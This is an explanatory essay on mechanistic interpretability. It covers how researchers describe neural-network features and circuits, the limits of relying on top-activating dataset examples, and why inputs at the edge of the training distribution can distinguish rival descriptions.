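# Using out-of-distribution inputs to find out what a feature or circuit does

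## What are features and circuits, and how do researchers find out what they do?

Neural networks learn from examples. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the network produces the right outputs. No programmer decides what any single weight is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the description makes correct predictions.

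Researchers usually work out what a part of a network does by running a large collection of text or images through the network, picking out the inputs to which the part responds most strongly, and looking for what those inputs have in common. Less often, they test the part on inputs that were rare or absent in the network's training data. Two descriptions that imply the same responses to ordinary data may imply different responses to these unusual inputs, in which case the part's actual response is evidence against one of them.

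### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give the example of a neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. On inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer has weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its total is about −3.02 and ReLU sets its activation to zero. A neuron is usually said to fire when its activation is above zero, so only the first neuron fires here.

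Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every neuron has a separate activation at every token. They also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. One simple kind of head attends from each token to the one just before it.

A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in a layer. If three neurons have activations of 0.67, 1.57 and 0, then the direction with weights 0.6, 0.8 and 0 has an activation of about 1.66. A feature is a direction that researchers take to stand for one property of the input, which is a hypothesis that can be wrong. For example, in *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation.

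Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number equal to the first feature minus the second. A positive value means that the first feature is present, a negative value means that the second is, and zero means that neither is. The encoding fails only when both are present, because 1 − 1 is also zero. If each feature appears independently in one input in a hundred, both appear together in one input in ten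 thousand.

Their next example puts three features in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. A simple decoder reads any one of them perfectly when it appears alone. If all three are equally active they cancel, and the layer's state is identical to its state when nothing is present. A network can therefore store features in a way that works almost perfectly on average over its training data and fails completely on a combination that the data rarely contain. (Polysemantic and superposed are not synonyms, though. Rotate two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees and both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap, and nothing is lost.)

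If neurons are the wrong unit, researchers need another way to find features, and the most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In a small example from Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, an SAE split the activations of a 512-neuron layer into more than 4,000 features. The rewriting loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-4 in which replacing one set of activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature SAE made the model predict text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. SAE features are therefore estimates of what a model represents, and what the reconstruction leaves out may matter.

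A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a particular task. For example, InceptionV1 has a car neuron that responds when earlier features detect windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. The best-known example from language is how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a few groups of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output. One test of a proposed circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full model's output when run alone. From here on, "component" means any of these parts, from a neuron to a circuit.

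### From activations to a description

The idea of studying a neuron by seeing which images activate it comes from neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces it to the 1950s, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for bars of light in certain positions and orientations. Researchers on image networks adopted this approach, often looking at the nine photographs that activated a neuron most.

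Looking at examples by hand does not scale to models with millions of features. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a description for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open-source pipeline for interpreting SAE features. Recent papers follow much the same steps.

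Researchers first run a corpus through the model and record every activation. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. In their larger dictionary for the model Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of features never fired on this text, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the training data, 1% never fired. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that this creates a selection bias, because the choice of corpus determines which features researchers can score.

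Researchers then sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the feature and choose which to show. The inputs with the highest activations in the corpus are called top dataset examples or max-activating examples. Some pipelines use only these. For instance, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows the explaining model up to ten per feature. Others sample more widely. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quartile.

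A language model then reads the excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description of what the component responds to or does. The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues includes a worked example that marks "over the moon" in one excerpt and "till the cows come home" in another, with an activation for each token. The example's description is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

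The last step is scoring. A judge, usually another language model, receives the description and some fresh text and has to predict where the component is active. There are three common ways to set the task:

- In simulation, the judge predicts a number for every token, and the score is the correlation between these numbers and the true activations.
- In detection, the judge sees whole excerpts and says which ones activate the component. Given the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should accept an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.
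- In fuzzing, the excerpts arrive with certain tokens marked, and the judge says whether the marks are in the right places. For the same description, a mark on "tight end" is right, and marks on "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches are wrong.

The scores measure different things and sometimes disagree badly. Paulo and colleagues report that one feature's description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives about 0.5. The description named the right kind of word but was far too vague about the contexts in which the feature activates on it. When people rated descriptions directly, their ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

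In OpenAI's first attempt, just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Descriptions of SAE features do better. In the tests of Paulo and colleagues, their median score was around 0.75 for both fuzzing and detection, against 0.51 for random descriptions. But the scores depend heavily on which examples the explaining model saw. For one feature, the top examples led to a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered "buff", "buffs" and *Buffy*, the television series, and scored 0.93. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found the same weakness across many features. Its descriptions were usually right when they predicted an activation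 (a precision of 0.85), but they missed over a third of the activating cases (a recall of 0.64) because they mainly reflected the top examples.

Sampling widely does not always produce a better description. For another feature, the top examples were clearly about food and leftovers, and that description scored 0.89 on detection. When the explaining model was given a random sample of the feature's activations, it produced only a confused description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

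The inactive examples are also a problem because most pipelines draw them at random. A random sentence usually has nothing to do with the feature, so even an imprecise description can exclude it. A harder test uses near misses, which are inputs that resemble those that activate a component but activate it barely or not at all. For the tight-end feature, a near miss would be an excerpt about a football team's *defensive* end. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* approximates this test by adding inactive excerpts on which a similar feature fires.

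### Four kinds of input

Discussions of these methods often confuse how strongly an input activates a component with how common that kind of input is in the training distribution. The training distribution is the range of inputs in the training data and how often each kind occurs.

A given SAE feature is inactive on most typical inputs. Paulo and colleagues report that most features are active on less than 0.1% of their corpus.

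Top dataset examples are extreme in how strongly they activate a feature, but they need not be unusual as text, since they come from the same corpus as the other examples. A sentence about a chemical buffer is ordinary English, even if it produces the highest activation in 10 million tokens. Describing the choice between methods as one between typical and extreme inputs is therefore misleading.

Inputs near a component's firing threshold activate it weakly or just fail to activate it, and ordinary corpora contain many of them. For example, photographs that moderately activate the curve detectors in InceptionV1 mostly show imperfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle. According to *Feature Visualization*, an advantage of real data is that researchers can look across the whole range of activations, whereas optimising an input to excite a neuron generally produces one extreme example.

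We can't predict how strongly an input will activate a feature just from knowing that it lies outside the training distribution. A scrambled list of words, or a prompt optimised by a search algorithm, might activate the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus, or weakly, or not at all. Researchers can't find such inputs by sorting the corpus by activation, because the corpus doesn't contain them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* acknowledges that its maps of an image network have a similar limit, since a sample of data shows only the activations within that sample's distribution.

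The most useful unusual inputs are probably edge inputs, which are rare in the training distribution or just outside it, but close enough to ordinary data that the model processes them in much the same way. Pure noise is too far from ordinary data to count. Synthetic examples, which people write or optimise for a test, may or may not be edge inputs. For instance, Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors on artificial curves drawn at many orientations, and some of those drawings must have looked much like the outlines in ordinary photographs. An input's absence from a corpus of ten million tokens is also weak evidence that it was rare in training, because modern models train on trillions of tokens, which may have included many similar inputs.

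### Unusual inputs and unusual activations

All of these tests change only the input. Researchers can also change the network's activations directly, which is called an intervention. They can set an activation to zero (ablation), copy in its value from another input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). Feucht and Bau describe two cases from image networks. In a scene classifier, removing a single unit that responds to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of scenes, switching on "door" units added doors where a door makes sense, but had no effect in places like the sky.

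Researchers use interventions to find out what happens after a component activates, which is sometimes easier to describe than what activates it. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

Strange inputs and forced activations can both put a network into an unfamiliar state, but evidence from one kind of test does not automatically apply to the other. When the input is strange, the network still computes every activation from that input with its own weights, so the resulting state is one that an input can produce. Forcing activations can create combinations that no input would produce, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that perturbation methods can take a model off its training distribution and provoke unusual behaviour.

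Researchers usually score a description on text similar to the text it was based on. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that even high-scoring descriptions "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts", because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. People have also read different meanings into the same direction in the language model BERT, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, call for stress tests on adversarial and out-of-distribution text. Can inputs at or beyond the edge of the training distribution show which of several descriptions of a component is right when ordinary data cannot? If a component responds unexpectedly to such an input, is the response evidence of what the component does, or only of how it fails?

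## How far can a component's strongest dataset examples be trusted?

Top dataset examples are a good starting point because they are real inputs, so a component's response to them is part of its normal behavior. Finding them takes little compute, since one pass over a corpus yields every component's activations and researchers need to keep only the highest few for each. The examples also often show an obvious pattern. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that OpenAI found GPT-4 wrote better descriptions of GPT-2's neurons from highly activating excerpts than from random ones.

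Still, the descriptions in layer 10 of GPT-2 had an average simulation score of only 0.147. Even a score above 0.8 was a limited success, since OpenAI took it to mean only that a description accounted for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons and found that their descriptions were still far from faithful predictions of when the neurons activate.

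### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known warning about top examples predates all of this work. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ran every sentence through BERT, an early language model from Google, and recorded the final layer's state at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They treated each of the 768 numbers in this state as the activation of one neuron.

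They then looked at the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly. Among the Quora questions, these were about the meaning of songs, such as "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" Among the question-answering passages, they began with a date, such as 15 September 1940, when a pilot rammed a German bomber, or 16 June 2006, when Everton football club discussed a new stadium. In the novels, they described a character taking something out, like a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A researcher with only one of these corpora would probably have been quite confident about what the neuron does.

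To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and some were just ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern in:

- 20 of the 25 sets from neurons (80%)
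- 27 of the 33 sets from random directions (82%)
- 4 of the 29 sets of random sentences (14%)

The low figure for random sentences suggests that the patterns in top examples are mostly real, in that the sentences do have something in common. But such a pattern is very weak evidence about what a neuron represents, because the top examples for random directions looked just as meaningful, and nobody had any reason to think those directions represented anything. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

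(The tie between neurons and random directions is less surprising than it may seem. The 768 numbers are coordinates of BERT's final state, and the network doesn't apply a rule like ReLU to each of them separately, so there was never much reason to expect the coordinates to be more meaningful than other directions.)

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow slice of English. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's 768 numbers. The top examples for a direction therefore come from a different region of BERT's space in each corpus. Pooling the corpora would not have solved the problem. In pairwise comparisons between corpora, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped 38% of the time, so a pooled list would often have mixed several patterns. In the other cases, one corpus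 would have supplied the whole list.

Another cause is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. If one question about song lyrics lies far along some direction, its neighbours probably do too, so the top ten will share a topic whichever direction is chosen. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances among a direction's top examples matched the distances between those examples and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators saw a pattern and 0.010 where they did not. Both numbers are small, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0004).

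The last cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Unusual sentences were also overrepresented among the top examples. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of questions furthest from all the others made up 48% of all top activations. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 neurons. But these outliers don't explain the whole illusion, which persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1%, and even the most distant 10%.

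BERT's directions can still be meaningful, since a few relationships between neurons and words did generalise across corpora. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a consistent trend, with the word becoming steadily more common or steadily rarer as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would give 1.7%. The trend held in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, where chance would give almost none. However, a list of ten top sentences from one corpus is not enough to tell these relationships from the much larger number that did not generalise.

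### The same feature on different text

BERT is an old model, and its neurons were always unlikely to be easy to interpret. SAE features should be easier. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests whether the scores for descriptions of SAE features remain stable when researchers change details that shouldn't matter.

The experiments used SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. In one experiment, the researchers took examples from four corpora: the Pile, which the SAEs were trained on, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. In another, they kept the corpus fixed and five times showed the explaining model ten examples drawn at random from a feature's 100 strongest. Most researchers would accept any of these draws as "the top examples". They also swapped the explaining model, and had a language model reword each description without changing its meaning.

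The scores were simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth called purity, which measures whether a feature's highest activations fall on text that clearly shows the described concept. For each, the paper reports a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. A value of 0 means two scores for the same feature differ as much as the scores of two different features. Estimates can also be slightly negative. The paper counts values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or higher as good. Each table cell lists the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

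| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of top examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

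Every coefficient for corpus and draw is poor, and the feature rankings are no better. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random sets of ten would. With 200 features, that random overlap averages half a feature.

A mean or median score can stay nearly the same across datasets while the scores of individual features change. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four corpora, although individual features' scores rose and fell. This probably explains why Paulo and colleagues concluded that the choice of dataset matters little. Their median detection score moved only from 0.74 to 0.76 when they switched from their usual web text to the Pile.

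A low coefficient for corpus could mean that a feature is specific to one domain, as the paper acknowledges, rather than that the top examples are misleading. The description of a feature that responds to legal language, for example, should score differently on contracts and on code. The paper counters that reliability was poor even between the Pile and C4, which it treats as two samples of general web text. I find this only partly convincing, since the Pile also contains code and scientific papers.

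The poor coefficients for draw can't be due to domains, because every draw came from the same corpus. But some of the variation is probably noise in the test itself. Detection used only ten activating and ten inactive sequences per feature, so a few unlucky sequences could change a score a lot. A feature's descriptions also stayed similar, according to automated measures, even when their scores did not. And except for fuzzing, the scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed and the test sequences stayed the same. This suggests that the study is stronger evidence against the scores than against the descriptions. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on top examples, because a score is the usual way to check whether the pattern in them is real.

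A feature's strongest examples can lead to a wrong description of it, as a case in *From Input to Output* (2026) shows. Neuronpedia, an online library of features, had 45 examples for one feature, most of them centred on the English word "the". The researchers then tried every token in the model's vocabulary in short templates. Their first scan found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the library's examples. The 22 included "inthe" and the Italian words "nel" and "nella", which both mean "in the", and related forms turned up in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The feature seems to respond to expressions of location in many languages, which would be hard to guess from the 45 examples. The library holds only a selection of examples, so the missing tokens may well occur elsewhere in the corpus.

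### Text that fits the pattern but leaves the feature inactive

A list of activating examples can't show which similar inputs fail to activate a feature. Suppose all of a feature's top examples are harmful requests. The feature might respond to harmful requests in general, or only to some of them, and the list would look the same in both cases.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens. For each SAE feature, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it. For example, if the excerpts all mention watermelons, new sentences about watermelons should activate the feature too.

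The writing model received no description of the feature. With one, a failure could have meant either that the feature was unreliable or that the description was wrong. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Few features that looked clear turned out to be unreliable, at least among those this study could test. In an SAE with a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had descriptions that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (under 2%) responded to a fifth or fewer.

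The new texts might have failed to activate the feature because they were poor imitations of its real examples. To check, people compared texts with the real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 failed texts as indistinguishable from the real examples, and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the corpus texts that did activate the feature as indistinguishable. Ordinary sentences that fitted the pattern were therefore enough to produce the failures.

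Larger dictionaries made the problem worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million, so the share of new texts that failed to activate the feature roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven different designs, including one intended to scale better.

One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE's training rewards it for using few features at a time, so a general feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra when a more specific algebra feature is available. The absence of algebra would be easy to miss in the mathematics feature's top examples, because they would all still be about mathematics.

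The study excluded features with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped responding when the researchers cut their examples down to about 20 tokens. This removed 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs. The results therefore apply to fairly common features that need little context. The excluded features may well be worse. If a feature stops responding to its own examples once they are shortened, part of what it responds to lies outside the excerpt, and an explaining model that sees only the excerpt can't find it.

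### Sampling more widely and adding near misses

Descriptions based on top examples can be too narrow and miss weaker activations, or too broad and cover inputs that leave the component inactive. Each problem has a partial remedy.

Showing the explaining model examples from the whole range of activations is the remedy for descriptions that are too narrow. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to test five methods of describing neurons in two image networks, with 90 images for each of 200 neurons. They criticise methods that use only highly activating images for producing overly specific descriptions, and think one method succeeded because it was the only one designed to explain the entire range. They also suspect that this is less of a problem for SAE features, because the examples that activate a feature representing one property should be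 similar at every strength.

Measurements by Paulo and colleagues fit that guess. They compared ways of choosing examples on more than 500 SAE features, and tested each description on 100 inactive excerpts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation range. When the explaining model was given examples from across the range instead of only the top ones, the median fuzzing score rose from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. These gains are small compared with the differences between features, since the middle half of the detection scores spanned about 0.2.

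On another of their tests, top examples did slightly better, with a median of 0.70 against 0.68. This test uses a small model to check whether a description is closer in meaning to the activating excerpts than to the inactive ones. It deserves less weight because its scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, much lower than that of fuzzing scores.

The small overall gain combines two opposite effects. Descriptions from top examples worked better for rejecting inactive text but worse for recognising activating text, especially when the activation was weak. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on only the strongest activations would have missed this weakness. Such tests are still in use. The detection score in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for example, uses a feature's top ten sequences as its activating examples.

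A description may not need to cover weak activations. One that mentions only buffers, for the feature whose top examples were about buffers and whose other examples included *Buffy*, leaves out little that matters if the weaker activations don't affect the rest of the model. Detection can't show whether weak activations matter, because it counts weak and strong activations equally and doesn't measure how either affects the model's output.

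Some recent pipelines therefore use both top and random examples. In *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), the explaining model sees a feature's five strongest examples and five random ones from its activating set. It is told to read both because the random set "guards against over-fitting to the most extreme cases". This seems sensible, because random examples alone sometimes obscure a pattern that is clear in the top examples.

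Adding near misses to the test can expose descriptions that are too broad. Random inactive text seldom does, as the research group EleutherAI noted in a 2024 post. For instance, if a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" will pass a test on random text almost as easily as the correct description.

The choice of inactive excerpts can substantially change a description's score. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests each description on 20 activating excerpts, ten with no activation and ten near misses. A feature for the tight end position in American football, for example, might be described only as "American football". With 20 random inactive excerpts, a judge using that description would probably get all 40 right. If ten of the inactive excerpts were instead about other football positions,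 the judge would wrongly accept those ten, and accuracy would fall to 75%.

There is less evidence about how much near misses change scores in practice. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through features with similar directions, but do not test this. They cite two earlier projects in which a significant fraction of descriptions did not distinguish between similar features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses this kind of near miss, with up to 50 per feature, and reports the results separately from those for random inactive text. This is good practice because a combined score could hide a description that fails only on near misses.

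Searching a corpus for near misses works only if the corpus contains them. It contains plenty for a football feature, because people write about every position on the field. For other features, the input that would separate two descriptions may be a combination that almost nobody writes. If both descriptions fit every excerpt in the corpus equally well, no sampling method can show which one is right.

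## Why might inputs at the edge of the training data reveal more?

When two descriptions of a component fit every excerpt in a corpus equally well, researchers have to look for evidence elsewhere. The argument for looking at the edge of the training distribution has four premises:

1. In ordinary data, many properties occur together, so several descriptions of a component can predict the same activations.
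2. Only an input for which the descriptions predict different activations can help decide between them.
3. Such inputs are rare in ordinary data or absent from it.
4. A model processes edge inputs in much the same way as ordinary data, so a component's response to them is evidence of what it ordinarily does.

If all four claims are true, a few well-chosen edge inputs can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. The second claim is almost a matter of logic. The other three are about data and networks, and each is false in some cases.

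### Properties that occur together

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners usually photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network could therefore do very well by detecting traces of the camera. Its answers on such photographs would look the same whether it had learned about animals or cameras. A phone picture of a wolf would be more useful, because a network that relied on the camera would classify the wolf as a pet.

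*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs using training images whose top-left pixel is always red. It may have learned the intended rule, or it may have learned a rule that gives the intended answer when that pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. The two rules agree on every training image but disagree on every image whose top-left pixel is yellow.

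Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Aaronson and colleagues trace their example to a puzzle the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter, so every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Nobody expects emeralds to turn blue or a real classifier to reverse its answers because of one pixel. But the data fit both rules in each case, so that confidence has to come from beliefs about which rules are plausible.

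The same problem arises for a single neuron. If the photographs that activate a neuron most all show dogs, the neuron might be responding to fur, muzzles, or the lawns where people photograph dogs. *Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that optimising an image to activate the neuron can help, since the result should contain what makes the neuron fire and leave out what usually only appears alongside it.

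The problem is worse when the corpus is narrow. Properties are seldom perfectly correlated in a broad collection of text or images, but they are much more closely correlated in a narrow one, which is part of why a single BERT neuron could seem to have three different meanings.

### Retrievers or floppy ears?

A made-up example shows how much one unusual input can be worth. Suppose that a unit in an image classifier fires on twenty photographs, all of golden retrievers. One researcher thinks that the unit detects golden retrievers, and another thinks that it detects floppy ears. (The unit and all the numbers here are invented.)

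Golden retrievers have floppy ears, so both descriptions predict that the unit will fire on each photograph, say with probability 0.95. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed response under one description divided by its probability under the other:

0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1

Researchers update on a new observation by multiplying their previous odds by this ratio. If they started by thinking the two descriptions were equally likely, they should still think so after twenty photographs or twenty thousand.

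Now the researchers show the network a picture of a toy rabbit with floppy ears. The unit has a 0.05 chance of firing if it detects golden retrievers and a 0.9 chance if it detects floppy ears. If it fires, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, so even odds become 18 to 1, and the probability of the floppy-ear description rises from 50% to about 95%. If it stays silent, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.1, or 9.5, in favour of golden retrievers, so the researchers learn something from either response.

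However, the ratio compares only these two descriptions. The unit might instead respond to soft, light-brown surfaces, which both the toy and the dogs have. Both descriptions would then be wrong, even if the evidence strongly favored one over the other.

Something similar happened when Golan and colleagues used this approach to compare theories of human vision. Their theories were nine models that classify handwritten digits, and they wanted to know which one judges images most as people do. Ordinary digits were little help because the models mostly agreed on them. So the researchers made images on which two models disagreed, which they call controversial stimuli. Ideally, they would have chosen the images that they expected to reduce their uncertainty most, but this was too difficult to calculate for complex networks. They used a simpler score instead. For an image that model A should see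 as a 7 and model B as a 3, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

The score is high only if each model gives a high probability to its own digit and a low probability to the other. The researchers started from random noise, adjusted the image to raise the score, and counted the image as controversial if its score reached 0.75.

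Thirty people then rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. People can't agree with both models about a controversial image, so any clear human judgement counts against at least one model, and possibly both. When both models had learned only to map images to labels, the images usually looked meaningless to people. When one was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a recognisable digit, and people usually agreed with the generative model. Even the best model did not fully explain the human ratings.

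A test of a component has the same structure, with the component in place of the people and the descriptions in place of the models. Researchers should therefore check whether *any* of their descriptions fit the component's responses before they decide which one is best.

### Why the edge and not further out?

The figure of 18 assumed that the unit's response to the toy rabbit reflected what it normally detects. On a strange input, the response might instead be interference from other features that share the same neurons. Suppose that this happens with probability *e*, and that the unit then fires half the time, whatever it normally detects. If *p* is the probability of firing without interference, the overall probability is:

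(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × 0.5

| Chance of interference (*e*) | Chance of firing if it detects floppy ears | Chance of firing if it detects retrievers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.095 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.185 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Even a 10% chance of interference halves the ratio. At a 60% chance, the unit would have to fire on four such pictures to provide as much evidence as one picture without interference. That assumes the four pictures are independent, but pictures of similar toys probably are not, because whatever interferes with one is likely to interfere with the rest. After one picture, researchers who ignored a 60% chance of interference would be 95% confident in the floppy-ear description when they should be 67% confident.

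An input's value in this calculation depends on how far apart the two descriptions' predictions are and how likely the response is to be interference, not on how strange the input is. A golden retriever dyed bright pink is very unusual, but both descriptions predict that the unit will fire, so the ratio is still 1. The ratio is also 1 for television static if both descriptions predict that the unit won't fire.

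Inputs at the edge of the training distribution may reveal more than distant ones if interference becomes more likely further out. Researchers usually have to move some distance from typical data to break a correlation, but moving further after that increases the risk of interference without any benefit. *Feature Visualization* describes a similar trade-off for optimised images. Strong constraints keep the images realistic but may bring back misleading correlations. Weak constraints remove those correlations but make the images less connected to real use. Without any constraints, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that happens to excite the neuron.

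### Which changes can separate two descriptions?

A theorem by Aaronson and colleagues makes this more precise. They ask when a rule that fits the training data will also work on data from a different distribution. They consider sparse rules, which depend on at most *k* of an input's *n* properties. Let *f* be the true rule and let *h* be any sparse rule that gets every training example right. Suppose that *f* is sparse too, and that the number of training examples is at least

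*C* × (*d* + *k* log *n*) ÷ ε × log(1 ÷ (δε))

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such *h* agrees with *f* on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the new data. This holds as long as the properties that *f* or *h* uses occur in the same combinations, and equally often, in the new data as in training. All the other properties can change in any way at all. (*C* is a constant, and *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the rules are. The *k* log *n* term is the cost of not knowing in advance which properties matter.)

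The proof relies on the fact that neither rule uses the other properties, so how often the two rules disagree depends only on the joint distribution of the properties they do use. If that distribution stays the same, the rules disagree exactly as often as before.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a unit fires on golden retrievers or on floppy ears. If half the training photographs show retrievers with floppy ears and the other half show neither, the two descriptions agree on every photograph. They also agree on photographs taken at night, taken underwater or printed upside down, as long as retrievers and floppy ears still go together. Now suppose half the new photographs show retrievers with their ears hidden under hats, and the other half show floppy-eared rabbits. Retrievers and floppy ears are each as common as before, but the descriptions disagree on every photograph. To tell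 two descriptions apart, researchers need to change how the properties combine.

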